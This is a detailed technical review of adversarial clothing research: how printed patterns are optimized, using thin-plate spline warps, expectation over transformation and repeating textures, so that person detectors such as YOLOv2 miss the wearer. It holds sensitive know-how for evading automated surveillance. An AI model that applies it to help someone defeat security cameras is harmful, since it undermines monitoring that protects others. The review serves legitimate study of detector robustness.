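# Adversarial clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors despite folds and movement

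## Person detectors and why worn patterns are hard to design

Adversarial clothing carries a computed pattern that makes a person detector miss the wearer. A person detector is a neural network that draws boxes around people in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Automated surveillance usually starts with such a detector, and later steps, such as following someone from one frame to the next, use its boxes. Human observers can still see the wearer, and many of the patterns are conspicuous.

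The research began when Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, hid people from a person detector with a printed square of cardboard. The square was an adversarial patch, a pattern of limited size. Other groups soon put patches on T-shirts, and later printed full-coverage textures on whole dresses and outfits so that part of the pattern is visible from every side. All of them had to predict how a moving body distorts a printed pattern, and their methods have progressed from stretching a flat picture to simulating fabric on a walking figure.

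### From an image to boxes

*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) describes YOLOv2, a detector that was a common target in the early studies. The network reduces an image of 416 × 416 pixels to a grid of 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes at each cell, which gives 845 candidate boxes for every image. Each candidate has a position, a size, an "objectness" score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class of object, including "person". YOLOv2 does all this in one pass. Faster R-CNN, another frequent target, works in two stages, first proposing regions that probably contain something and then classifying their contents.

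Detectors usually produce several candidate boxes for the same person, so most finish with a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. The software discards every box below a confidence threshold, keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes the other boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats the last two steps with the boxes that are left (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023, *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*). It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

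The clean-up step makes a detector harder to fool than an image classifier, which gives one answer per image. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that if a pattern suppresses only the best candidate, non-maximum suppression picks the next one. To hide a person, the pattern has to suppress every candidate that overlaps that person, and there can be hundreds or thousands.

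### What counts as a miss

Experimenters count a box as a detection only if its confidence exceeds one threshold and its IoU with the person's true box exceeds another. The true box comes from a human annotator or the detector's own output on the unaltered picture.

Suppose an image shows one person, and the true box around them is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. The detector returns two boxes of the same width. Box A covers only the lowest 80 pixels, roughly the legs, with a confidence of 0.6. Box B covers the upper 160 pixels with a confidence of 0.3. Both lie inside the true box, so their IoU with it is 80/200 = 0.4 for A and 160/200 = 0.8 for B. Their IoU with each other is only 0.2, so non-maximum suppression keeps both.

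The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the detector misses the wearer. With a single image it can only be 0% or 100%, and the thresholds decide which:

| Confidence threshold | IoU threshold | Box that counts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | B | 0% |

Average precision (AP) removes the need to pick a confidence threshold. The evaluator accepts boxes in descending order of confidence and tracks precision, the share of accepted boxes that are right, and recall, the share of real people found so far. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines AP as the area under the curve of precision against recall. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, box A comes first and is wrong, so precision and recall are both 0. Box B is right, which raises precision to 1/2 and recall to 1. The usual calculation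 takes the highest precision reached at each level of recall or above, so the AP is 0.5. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, box A is right and the AP is 1. A successful attack lowers AP and raises ASR. Studies choose different thresholds, so their ASRs are not directly comparable.

Detectors have changed considerably since these studies began. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a family of models that output final boxes without non-maximum suppression. They take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a T4 graphics card and reach an average precision (AP) of 40.9 to 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. Researchers designing adversarial clothing have been slower to switch to newer detectors. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) still optimized their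 garments against YOLOv3, a model from 2018.

### Computing a pattern

Training a detector means adjusting its weights until the boxes it draws match those in labelled photographs. To compute an adversarial pattern, researchers freeze the weights and adjust the pattern's pixels instead. They paste the current pattern onto people in photographs, run the detector and record its confidence. Then they compute the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel of the pattern would change the confidence. They shift all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the confidence, and repeat the cycle many times. This method, called gradient descent, requires access to the detector's weights. A pattern may also affect a detector it was not optimized for, which is called transfer.

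Because a detector produces so many candidate boxes, an attack has to specify which confidence scores to lower. Thys and colleagues lower the highest objectness score in the image. Wu and colleagues add up a penalty for every candidate whose score is above a safety margin, so their method ignores boxes that the detector would reject anyway. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) lower the person score of whichever box overlaps the true box most.

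A pattern optimized for one fixed view tends to fail as soon as the view changes. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Written for person detectors, the objective is

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\big[\, f\big(t(x, \delta)\big) \,\big]$$

Here δ is the pattern and x is a photograph drawn at random from a collection X. The transformation t, drawn at random from a distribution T, places the pattern on the person in x and varies its angle, size, light and shape. The function f is the detector's confidence that the person is there. 𝔼 is the average over these random draws, and δ* is the pattern with the lowest average confidence. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each step of gradient descent estimates it from a few new draws.

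Athalye and colleagues worked with image classifiers. Their best-known object is a 3D-printed turtle whose surface they optimized so that a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. Because the plastic turtle doesn't bend, T had to cover only viewpoint, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. Even then, T was an approximation, because sampling the true distribution would require a perfect model of the physics. For clothing, T must also include the ways fabric deforms, because gradient descent optimizes a pattern only for the deformations in T. Much of the difference between designs comes from what their makers include in T.

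### The cardboard patch

Thys and colleagues designed a patch of about 40 × 40 centimetres to target YOLOv2. They ran the detector over the Inria dataset of pedestrian photographs, pasted the patch at a fixed position within each box it produced, and optimized the patch's pixels. The transformations in their T were modest: rotation by up to 20 degrees each way, random scaling, added noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. Two further terms in the objective favoured printable colours and smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels.

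In a test on digitally edited images, the best patch cut the detector's recall from 100% to 26.46% at a confidence threshold of 0.4. Recall on the clean images was 100% by definition, because the detector's own output on them served as the ground truth. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for only a small portion of the effect. The effect also depended on which score the patch was designed to lower. Targeting the "person" score alone left recall at 77.58%, and patches that targeted class scores tended to make the detector report some other object. The detector classified one of these patches as a teddy bear, and it looked like one to people too.

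The physical test was much less thorough than the digital one. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the patch printed on a board and reported that it seemed to work quite well, but they did not count frames. They also found that the holder had to keep the board in the right place, and most of the failures in the digital test involved an off-centre patch. They said a T-shirt version would still need a "sophisticated clothing simulation".

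A pattern on a rigid board is easier to design because all its points move together. Nearly every change in its image comes from position, size, tilt or lighting, which a few random numbers can simulate. The holder can also keep the board flat and facing the camera, which nobody can do with the front of a shirt while walking.

### Folding, turning and continuous movement

Moving the pattern from a board to a garment causes three separate problems, and a design that handles one can still fail on another.

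Wrinkles in fabric hide parts of the pattern and stretch or compress others, and they change with every step. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the code for the cardboard patch on their own training videos, printed the result on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 18% of frames. It missed the wearer in 57% when the shirt carried their own pattern, which they optimized with thin-plate splines (smooth warps that imitate cloth). A third shirt, made by their method without the cloth warps, reached 37%, so the warps account for about 20 of the 39 percentage points between the first two shirts.

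The wearer also turns, which hides part of the pattern. The ASR of the T-shirt just described held steady until the wearer had turned about 20 degrees from the camera, and fell sharply at 30. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the "segment-missing" problem and showed that it weakens even a perfectly flat pattern. The cardboard patch, pasted whole onto test images, lowered YOLOv2's AP from 1.000 to 0.352. They then tiled a sheet with copies of the same patch and cut out patch-sized pieces at random, so each piece typically contained fragments of several copies. Those pieces lowered the AP only to 0.827, while random colours gave 0.963. The arrangement of the whole pattern evidently matters. Wu and colleagues similarly found that one of their printed posters performed poorly when they held it upside down.

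A garment has to keep working as its wearer moves. A camera that records 25 frames a second gives the detector 25 chances a second to find the wearer. If a garment defeated the detector in 90% of frames, and each frame were independent, the wearer would go undetected for a full second with a probability of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. Misses and detections therefore come in runs, and an ASR averaged over frames does not measure how long the runs last. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvSerial* that only failures sustained over consecutive frames compromise a working surveillance system, because its tracking software relies on steady detections. Zhou and colleagues write that earlier garments were optimized one frame at a time and that their effect fades over a long video of someone walking.

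Adversarial patches lose some of their effectiveness between digital and physical tests for reasons unrelated to cloth. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, list several, including fine detail lost in printing and differences between cameras. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these effects with "paper dolls", printed photographs of people that they dressed in paper patches and photographed again. The patches did clearly worse on the dolls than in digital tests, and only slightly better than on large posters. Wu and colleagues attributed most of that loss to the camera's pixelation, compression and image processing. Their sweatshirts reached a success rate of about 50% against YOLOv2. A better model of cloth would presumably not recover the loss caused by the camera.

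### Meshes, UV maps and differentiable renderers

Warping a flat picture can imitate wrinkles, but it cannot show the side or back of a person. Many later designs therefore start from a mesh, a 3D surface made of small triangles. One mesh represents the body and others represent the garments. Moving the corners of the triangles changes the pose or the folds without changing which triangles are connected.

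The pattern is a flat image, and a UV map connects it to the mesh. The map assigns each corner of each triangle a point on the image, whose axes are called U and V, so every spot on the garment has its own place in the image. Hu and colleagues (2023) took their UV maps from the garment-design program Clo3D, where the map consists of the flat pieces of cloth that make up the garment. Distances within each triangle match between the map and the 3D surface, so a tailor can print the pieces, cut them out and sew them together. Points that meet at a seam may therefore lie far apart on the map.

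A renderer turns the mesh and the pattern into a picture. For each pixel, it finds the nearest triangle along the line of sight, works out where the line meets it, and looks up the colour at the matching point on the UV map. With pose and lighting fixed, Athalye and colleagues write the result as Mx + b, where x is the texture, b is the background and M records how much each texture pixel contributes to each pixel of the picture. A differentiable renderer makes these contributions available to gradient descent, which can then trace a change in the detector's confidence back through the picture to individual points on the cloth. SoftRas and PyTorch3D, two widely used examples, also keep the gradients smooth by blending triangles instead of choosing a single one for each pixel, as Huang and colleagues explain. A renderer draws only the folds already in the mesh, which must come from random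 warps or from a cloth simulation that computes how fabric stretches, bends and touches the body over time.

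## The adversarial T-shirt and the flat warp model of cloth

In *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues were apparently the first to account for wrinkles when optimizing a pattern to be worn. The 2020 paper on their three T-shirts is a revised version, with more test footage and somewhat lower success rates. Their model treats the front of a shirt as a flat picture that slides and stretches within the plane of the image, with these movements taken from video of a real shirt. It does not simulate a 3D body or the fabric itself.

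### Filming a checkerboard

To record how a shirt deforms, the team printed a checkerboard on one and filmed people moving in it. Software can easily find the points where the squares meet, and this 8 × 16 grid of points moves with the cloth. The team used one frame as the anchor and had to work out where each part of the shirt in that frame had moved to in another frame.

A person first marks four corners of the cloth region in both frames. The four pairs of corners determine a perspective transformation, which describes how the image of a flat board changes when the board moves, tilts or comes closer. After this transformation aligns the two frames, most of the remaining difference between them comes from the cloth bending. The software matches the checkerboard points in the two frames, and a thin-plate spline (TPS) turns the 128 pairs into a smooth warp of the whole region.

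In most cases the software found all 128 points. When it missed some, Xu and colleagues matched each point in one frame to the nearest point in the other and kept the pair only if the two lay within a set distance. This procedure probably biases the fitted warps toward gentler deformations. The camera can't see points inside deep folds, so the most crumpled parts of the shirt tend to drop out of the data, as do points that moved farther than the set distance.

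### The formula

Bookstein (1989), in *Principal Warps*, developed the TPS as a warp for comparing biological shapes, such as two skulls with matching landmarks. The matched points are called control points. For a location p = (φ, ψ) in the anchor frame, the warp gives a displacement

$$\Delta(\mathbf{p}) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U\big(\lVert \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i - \mathbf{p} \rVert\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

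where p̂ᵢ is the i-th of n control points. One such formula gives the horizontal displacement and another the vertical one. The terms with a₀, a₁ and a₂ shift, stretch or shear the whole picture evenly, and keep straight lines straight. All the bending comes from the sum, in which each control point contributes a round bump or dent with its own weight cᵢ.

The weights follow from a system of linear equations:

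$$\begin{bmatrix} K & P \\ P^{\top} & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{c} \\ \mathbf{a} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \hat{\boldsymbol{\Delta}} \\ \mathbf{0} \end{bmatrix}$$

Entry (i, j) of K is U applied to the distance between control points i and j. Row i of P is (1, φᵢ, ψᵢ), and Δ̂ is the vector of measured displacements. The first n equations make the warp move every control point exactly to its measured position. The last three require the weights to sum to zero, both on their own and when each is multiplied by its control point's φ or ψ coordinate. With 128 control points there are 131 equations, which the software solves once for each direction.

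Many smooth functions pass through the same control points. The TPS is the one that minimizes the "bending energy"

$$I_f = \iint \left( f_{xx}^2 + 2f_{xy}^2 + f_{yy}^2 \right) dx\,dy$$

in which the subscripts denote second derivatives. Donato and Belongie, in *Approximate Thin Plate Spline Mappings*, explain that the three extra conditions on the weights are there to keep this integral finite.

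The name comes from a thin steel plate pinned at various heights. For small deflections, the plate settles into the shape with the lowest bending energy. Bookstein lists the idealizations behind this analogy, including that there is no gravity and that deformation within the plane of the plate takes no energy. He also notes that the analogy no longer holds when the displacements lie within the picture instead of at right angles to it. The TPS was therefore never a physical model of fabric. Gravity shapes a hanging shirt, and most fabrics bend much more easily than they stretch, while the TPS penalizes only bending and can stretch a whole picture evenly without penalty.

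### A worked example

A case with five control points can be solved by hand, using natural logarithms. The corners (±1, ±1) of a square stay fixed, and the centre (0, 0) moves by 1. By symmetry, the four corners have the same weight w, and a₁ and a₂ are zero. The weights must add up to zero, so w = −c/4, where c is the weight of the centre.

The centre lies √2 from each corner, and U(√2) = ln 2. Since the centre moves by 1,

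$$a_0 + 4w\ln 2 = a_0 - c\ln 2 = 1$$

Seen from one corner, two of the other corners lie at a distance of 2 and the third at 2√2. The corresponding values of U are 4 ln 2, 4 ln 2 and 12 ln 2. Since the corner doesn't move,

$$a_0 + c\ln 2 + 20w\ln 2 = a_0 - 4c\ln 2 = 0$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 3c ln 2 = 1. The centre weight is therefore c = 1/(3 ln 2) ≈ 0.481, each corner weight is about −0.120, and the constant a₀ is 4/3.

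At the point (0.5, 0), the squared distances are 0.25 to the centre, 1.25 to the two nearer corners and 3.25 to the two farther ones. U takes the values −0.173, 0.139 and 1.915, so

$$\Delta(0.5,\,0) \approx 1.333 + 0.481(-0.173) - 0.120 \times 2\,(0.139 + 1.915) \approx 0.76$$

The same calculation gives 0.92 at (0.25, 0) and 0.37 at (1, 0), on the edge of the square. Moving a single point also moves the points around it, and the displacement fades gradually with distance. The warp has no kink even at the control point, because the slope of U shrinks to zero there. A warp with many control points is a sum of such bumps plus an even stretch, so it is smooth too.

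### What a flat warp leaves out

A crease in a shirt can be a few millimetres wide, and the cloth changes direction abruptly across it. To imitate one, a TPS needs control points close together on both sides, so the spacing of the grid limits which creases it can reproduce. The bending energy doesn't impose this limit, because the equations fit every control point however much bending that requires. A crease that falls between two checkerboard points has almost no effect on the data, and the warp joins those points with the smoothest surface available.

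A fold in cloth also hides the cloth beneath it. Bookstein notes that the warp is one-to-one only "as long as it does not fold", and expects no folds in biological data. The warp in the five-point example does fold if the centre moves by 2 instead of 1, and to the right. All the displacements double, so the point at 0.5 lands at about 2.01, while the point at 1 lands at about 1.73. The two points have swapped order, and part of the picture now lies on top of another part. On a real shirt the camera would see only the upper layer, but the formula has no depth, so it can't determine which layer that is.

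Developers of virtual try-on software, which warps a picture of a garment onto a photograph of a shopper, have used the TPS for years and met the same limits. In *Significance of Anatomical Constraints in Virtual Try-On*, Roy, Santra and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why the TPS fails when people bend or cross their arms. Its smoothness limits how sharply a sleeve can bend, and a single warp treats the garment as one flat object, so it can't lay a sleeve across the chest. They therefore warped the sleeves with a different formula, built around the elbow, and kept the TPS for the torso. That they considered the TPS adequate there is mildly reassuring for adversarial T-shirts, because a pattern on the front of a shirt mainly covers the torso.

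Two other try-on papers, *Shape-Guided Clothing Warping for Virtual Try-On* (2025) and *Limb-Aware Virtual Try-On Network with Progressive Clothing Warping* (2025), attribute the failures to TPS methods' limited degrees of freedom. This criticism applies less to the checkerboard shirt, because Xu and colleagues measured up to 128 points on the cloth itself, whereas try-on software typically uses a neural network to estimate the warp from two pictures. But more control points don't solve the problem of overlapping layers. *ClothFormer* (2022), a paper on video try-on, found that TPS warping copes with partly hidden clothes but gives them a visibly different shape from the one they have when worn.

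The warp model also leaves out shading. A warp moves colours without making them lighter or darker, while a real fold is usually bright on one side and dark on the other. The checkerboard videos must have recorded such shadows, but the method keeps only the positions of the points. The optimization includes random changes in brightness, but they aren't tied to the folds.

Finally, the warp can't represent parts of the body that the anchor frame doesn't show, because it can only rearrange what is in that frame. A cloth simulation like the one Zhou and colleagues use models the garment in 3D, so it can represent both overlapping layers and hidden sides.

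### An illustrated fit with no error figure

These omissions would matter little if the warp reproduced the real shirt closely enough for the detector, but Xu and colleagues don't measure whether it does. They show two frames of the checkerboard shirt and the result of warping one onto the other, but give no error for the fit. Nguyen and colleagues write in their survey that the method maps the pattern onto the body "precisely" with its actual wrinkles, which is more than the published evidence supports.

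The error at the control points would be uninformative anyway, since the equations make it zero. A useful test would fit the warp to some of the checkerboard points and measure how far it misplaces the others. Donato and Belongie ran a similar test on artificial data, a grid of 12 × 12 points about 10 units apart. Using 30% of the points, they predicted the full grid with a mean squared error below 2, or a typical miss of less than 1.5 units. However, they had distorted the grids with random TPS warps, so a TPS could in principle match them perfectly, which may not be true of cloth. In another example, a drawing of a fish, the mapping was poor wherever the control points were sparse. The checkerboard videos already contain everything needed to repeat the test on a shirt.

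### From the warp to a printed pattern

During optimization, each video frame receives the pattern through several nested steps. The 2019 version writes the altered frame as

$$x_i' = t_{\text{env}}\Big(A + t_{\text{person}}\big(B - C + M_{c,i} \circ t_{\text{TPS}}(\delta + v)\big)\Big)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The pattern δ gets random noise v, which stands for printing errors, and the TPS warp t_TPS bends the result. The mask M_{c,i} then cuts it to the outline of the shirt in frame i (∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). B is the part of the frame that contains the person and C is the original shirt, so B − C is the person with the shirt region left blank for the pattern. Next, t_person rescales, rotates or blurs the person and the pattern together. A is the background, and t_env varies the brightness of the whole frame.

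The composition separates the bending of the cloth from changes that affect the whole person. Expectation over transformation (EoT) then averages the detector's response over the video frames, the recorded warps and the random changes. In the revised version, the person's scale varies from half to double, and the contrast varies by 20%. That version also corrects for colour. To learn the correction, the team printed 960 colour cells on a T-shirt, photographed them and fitted a formula that maps intended colours to printed ones.

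Another term in the objective penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Raising its weight from 1 to 3 lowered the pattern's attack success rate (ASR) from 82% to 74% in the digital test, but raised it from 51% to 57% when the pattern was printed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the camera, which may not capture sharp detail well.

### Results on YOLOv2

The team filmed 40 videos of people wearing the checkerboard shirt in an office, an elevator, a hallway and two streets. The paper's main text describes all 40 as training data, but an appendix table lists 30 (1,469 frames) for training and 10 (534 frames) for the digital test. The physical test used 24 videos (928 frames) of people wearing printed shirts. Two of its four locations, the elevator and the hallway, also appear in the training footage.

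Against YOLOv2, the shirt's ASR was 74% in the digital test and 57% in the physical one. The older cardboard patch's ASR dropped from 24% to 18%. The detector's confidence threshold of 0.7 was fairly strict, but the detector still found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes, so the misses were mostly due to the shirts. With a lower threshold, it would presumably have found more of the wearers.

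The digital test probably overstates the benefit of the TPS warp. The software has to bend the pattern to fit each test frame, and the natural way to do this is to use the checkerboard again. If so, a pattern optimized for TPS warps is also tested on TPS warps. The 2019 version reports digital ASRs of 79% with the TPS and 52% without it, and some of that gap may exist only because the test uses the same model of cloth as the optimization. Physical tests avoid this problem because the fabric deforms by itself.

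The shirts also worked mainly against the detector they were designed for. In the 2019 version's digital test, patterns optimized for Faster R-CNN had a 65% success rate against it, but transferring patterns between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 gave success rates of only 9% and 11%. Including the TPS made almost no difference to transfer. Optimizing against both detectors at once, with extra weight at each step on whichever one the pattern was fooling less, produced a single pattern that reached 60% against Faster R-CNN and 65% against YOLOv2.

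The two versions of the paper give a rough idea of how stable the physical results are. In the 2019 version, with 10 test videos, the shirt reached 63% and the cardboard patch 27%. In the 2020 version, with 24 videos, they reached 57% and 18%. The team had also changed some optimization settings, so the new footage may not account for the whole difference. Still, a gap of a few percentage points between two shirts in this kind of test means little, especially because the frames of a video aren't independent.

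### Pose, angle and distance

Xu and colleagues filmed further tests with five new people, two women and three men, using two phones. The table compares shirts optimized with and without the TPS, and its first row repeats the results of the main physical test.

| Test | ASR without TPS | ASR with TPS | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main physical test | 37% | 57% | 20 |
| Crouching | 27% | 53% | 26 |
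| Sitting | 26% | 32% | 6 |
| Running | 52% | 63% | 11 |
| Office | 69% | 73% | 4 |
| Parking lot | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Crossroad | 51% | 54% | 3 |

The shirt with the TPS did better in every test, which is good evidence that modelling wrinkles helps. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because it averaged about 10 points over the six additional tests, half of what it was in the main test. The setting often mattered more than the warp. In the office, even the shirt without the TPS evaded detection in 69% of frames, well above the rate for the shirt with the TPS in the main test.

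Running was the most vigorous of the three poses but gave the best result, at 63%, while sitting gave the worst, at 32%. Crouching benefited most from the TPS, perhaps because it bunches the cloth in ways that the checkerboard videos partly covered. Sitting reduced both shirts to similar levels, so the cause may be something that neither version models, such as the lap hiding the lower part of the shirt or the different outline of a seated person. These explanations are guesses, since nobody tested them separately.

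Movement reduced the effect of another early design. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) describes a printed garment optimized to account for wrinkles, body curvature, viewing angle and partial covering. Its best physical success rate against YOLOv2 was 100% for people standing still and 77% for people in motion.

Turning was a more consistent problem. The curve of the chest may help explain why ASR dropped sharply between 20 and 30 degrees. As the chest turns, one edge of the pattern narrows and then disappears, while plain fabric comes into view on the other side. Foreshortening alone seems too weak to explain the drop, because a flat sheet turned by 30 degrees still shows about 87% of its width (cos 30°), and a perspective transformation can reproduce that change.

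Xu and colleagues also observed that the shirt fooled the detector more easily as the wearer walked towards the camera. They resized their training and digital test videos to 416 × 416 pixels, and at that resolution a distant shirt covers only a few dozen pixels, too few to preserve the details of a pattern.

### Random crumpling in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*

Wu and colleagues also tried the TPS and found that it made their patterns less effective. They generated random warps to imitate crumpled fabric instead of filming a shirt. They tested the resulting pattern and others in 630 photographs of printed posters, taken at 15 locations, and 360 photographs of clothes, taken at ten locations with the wearer facing towards or away from the camera at two distances. On posters, the pattern with random TPS warps did worse than the one they had optimized against YOLOv2 with only simple changes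 of position, angle and light. The warps also reduced the pattern's effectiveness on clothes, where wrinkles should have given it an advantage.

Their explanation is that such complicated transformations make the optimization harder, and the pattern also did worse in digital tests. This is compatible with the T-shirt results. A pattern has a limited number of pixels, and optimizing it for random warps may use much of their capacity on shapes that no shirt ever takes, whereas the checkerboard supplied warps from real cloth. The tests also differed in that one group took still photographs and the other filmed people moving. Neither group optimized the same pattern with both measured and random warps, which would have settled the question. Later designers kept using random warps. Hu and colleagues (2022) used them for AdvTexture, a repeating pattern for clothes seen from any side, and *A Single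 Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes their use in AdvCaT, camouflage clothes designed on a 3D body model.

The posters and clothes also differed in ways that had little to do with the warp, so a poster is evidently a poor substitute for a garment even when the pattern is the same. In digital tests, the pattern designed for YOLOv2 cut that detector's average precision (AP) from 63.6 to 10.7, while a plain grey patch cut it only to 48. The success rate of about 50% on sweatshirts counts only photographs in which the detector drew no box on the wearer. Often it drew several fragmentary boxes instead, so AP fell more clearly than the success rate rose. FCOS, a newer type of detector, was the easiest to fool with posters but resisted the clothes well. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a printed shirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training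 photographs.

### The crease formula in *DAP*

Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, replaced the TPS with a simpler formula for creases. Their main aim was a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, such as a dog, and still works on wrinkled cloth. For each crease, the software picks a random point on the patch and a vector V whose direction varies within a range of 5 degrees. It then moves every pixel by V times a multiplier:

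$$m = 1 - \frac{d^2 \sin^2\theta}{\text{width}^2 + \text{height}^2}$$

Here d is the pixel's distance from the chosen point, and θ is the angle between V and the line from that point to the pixel. Therefore, d sin θ is the pixel's distance from the crease line. Pixels on the crease line move by the full length of V, and those farther away move less.

The formula distorts the patch less than its name suggests. On a square patch with sides of length 1 and a crease running straight through the middle, no pixel is more than 0.5 from the crease. The multiplier is then at least 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, so the entire patch shifts by nearly the same amount. Even with a crease along one edge, the far side moves half as much as the near side. The printed formula moves pixels only parallel to the crease, so strips of the patch slide past each other without being squeezed together across it, although Guesmi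 and colleagues describe the transformation as compressing the pixels. Like a TPS, the formula also models neither hidden layers of cloth nor shadows.

In digital tests on pedestrian photographs, the patch nevertheless held up well under simulated deformation. The comparison was with a "naturalistic" patch from an image-generating network, whose designers had not included creases. The scores are mean average precision, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

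| Detector | DAP, flat | DAP, deformed | Naturalistic patch, flat | Naturalistic patch, deformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 6.54% | 15.44% | 10.02% | 69.20% |
| YOLOv3 | 32.63% | 37.70% | 34.93% | 77.37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.19% | 30.60% | 42.47% | 75.1% |
| YOLOv7 | 17.72% | 36.67% | 60.78% | 72.46% |

The naturalistic patch loses most of its effect on three of the four detectors, which confirms that a pattern can be very fragile if it wasn't optimized to withstand deformation. The test is less demanding for DAP than it looks, because the deformations appear to come from the same model that its optimization used. Patch size also mattered more than creases. Reducing the patch from 0.6 to 0.3 of the size of the person's box raised YOLOv3-tiny's score from 6.54% to 58.98%.

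The physical evidence for DAP consists of two videos, one for each patch, with the wearer about three metres from the camera. The wearer moved back and forth and from side to side, sometimes covered the print with a hand as a baseline, and deliberately made strong wrinkles in it. Guesmi and colleagues give a physical success rate of 65% against YOLOv3-tiny in their abstract, but that figure isn't in their table of physical results. The table gives 92.01% for DAP and 57.22% for the naturalistic patch, which they describe as the share of missed detections that were due to the patch. This is a different quantity from an ASR, so these numbers can't be compared with the 57% of the checkerboard-based T-shirt. The paper's digital "success rates" are different again, calculated as 100% minus the mean average precision.

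## AdvTexture, a repeating pattern for clothes seen from any side

The checkerboard-based T-shirt had its pattern only on the front, so it stopped working well when the wearer turned. Hu and colleagues (2022) designed AdvTexture to solve this problem by covering the whole garment. They printed it on a large sheet of polyester, from which a tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Their method optimizes the pattern so that any piece cut from the sheet works as an adversarial patch, and it does this without modeling the body.

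### Why tiled patches fail

Covering a garment with copies of the same patch only partly solves the segment-missing problem, in which part of the pattern is hidden when the wearer turns. From most angles the camera records the right half of one copy beside the left half of the next, and perhaps no complete copy. Gradient descent optimized the patch only as a complete square, which did not require either half to work on its own.

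To measure the problem, Hu and colleagues shifted the crop away from the original patch in small steps. The cardboard patch became less effective with every step. Tiling the patch reduced the loss, because part of the next copy entered the crop, but the effect still weakened. AdvTexture's effect stayed steady at every shift.

They also considered rendering the clothes on a 3D body, but decided against it because renderers had difficulty reproducing how cloth naturally deforms. An earlier team had rendered adversarial logos on 3D bodies, and the logos' success rate fell on bodies that weren't used in the optimization.

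Their remedy fits into expectation over transformation (EoT) by making the position of the crop one more random transformation in T. The most direct way to apply it is to optimize a large sheet of pixels and paste a different random crop onto people at each step. Hu and colleagues tried this with crops of 150 × 150 pixels. A sheet of 300 × 300 pixels lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 0.606, but a sheet of 900 × 900 lowered it only to 0.855, because each crop updates only a thirty-sixth of the larger sheet. Both sheets also have a fixed size, and a dress may need more cloth than either provides.

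### Stage one: a generator with no fixed output size

AdvTexture comes from a generator, a neural network that turns a grid of random numbers, called the latent, into a picture. Every layer of the generator is convolutional, meaning it computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of input values and uses the same weights everywhere. The generator can therefore accept a latent of any size, and a larger latent produces a larger picture.

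Jetchev, Bergmann and Vollgraf had already used this property to imitate ordinary textures in *Texture Synthesis with Spatial Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). For example, they trained a network on small pieces of a satellite image of Barcelona, and it could then generate street patterns of any size.

The AdvTexture generator has seven layers. In training, its latent has 128 random numbers at each of 9 × 9 positions, and the output is a colour picture of 324 × 324 pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that training on such small pictures is enough. Any crop of the output depends only on a limited block of the latent. The random numbers are independent and identically distributed, and the same weights process every block, so crops from different positions are statistically identical. If the generator produces effective crops in one place, it should produce them everywhere on the cloth.

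The proof does not cover the edges of the picture, where the layers fill in zeros for missing neighbours. It also assumes that no layer enlarges the picture, yet the output is 36 times as wide as the latent. When layers enlarge the picture, the result is exact only for crops a whole number of latent positions apart. The shift test suggests that this makes little difference in practice.

### The adversarial and information terms

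The generator should produce crops that fool the detector, and it should produce many different ones. To express the first aim, Hu and colleagues give every possible crop τ̃ an energy U, which is low if the crop is effective, and define a probability that rises as the energy falls:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{\tau}) = \frac{e^{-U(\tilde{\tau})}}{Z}, \qquad U(\tilde{\tau}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(U_{\text{obj}} + \alpha\, U_{\text{TV}}\right)$$

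U_obj is the average confidence of the detector's boxes after the software has warped the crop, changed its size and brightness, and pasted it onto people in photographs. U_TV is the same kind of smoothness penalty as in the T-shirt's objective, and α sets its weight. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β determines how much more probable effective crops are. If β were 0.1, a crop that lowered the average confidence by 0.1 more than an equally smooth one would be e ≈ 2.7 times as probable.

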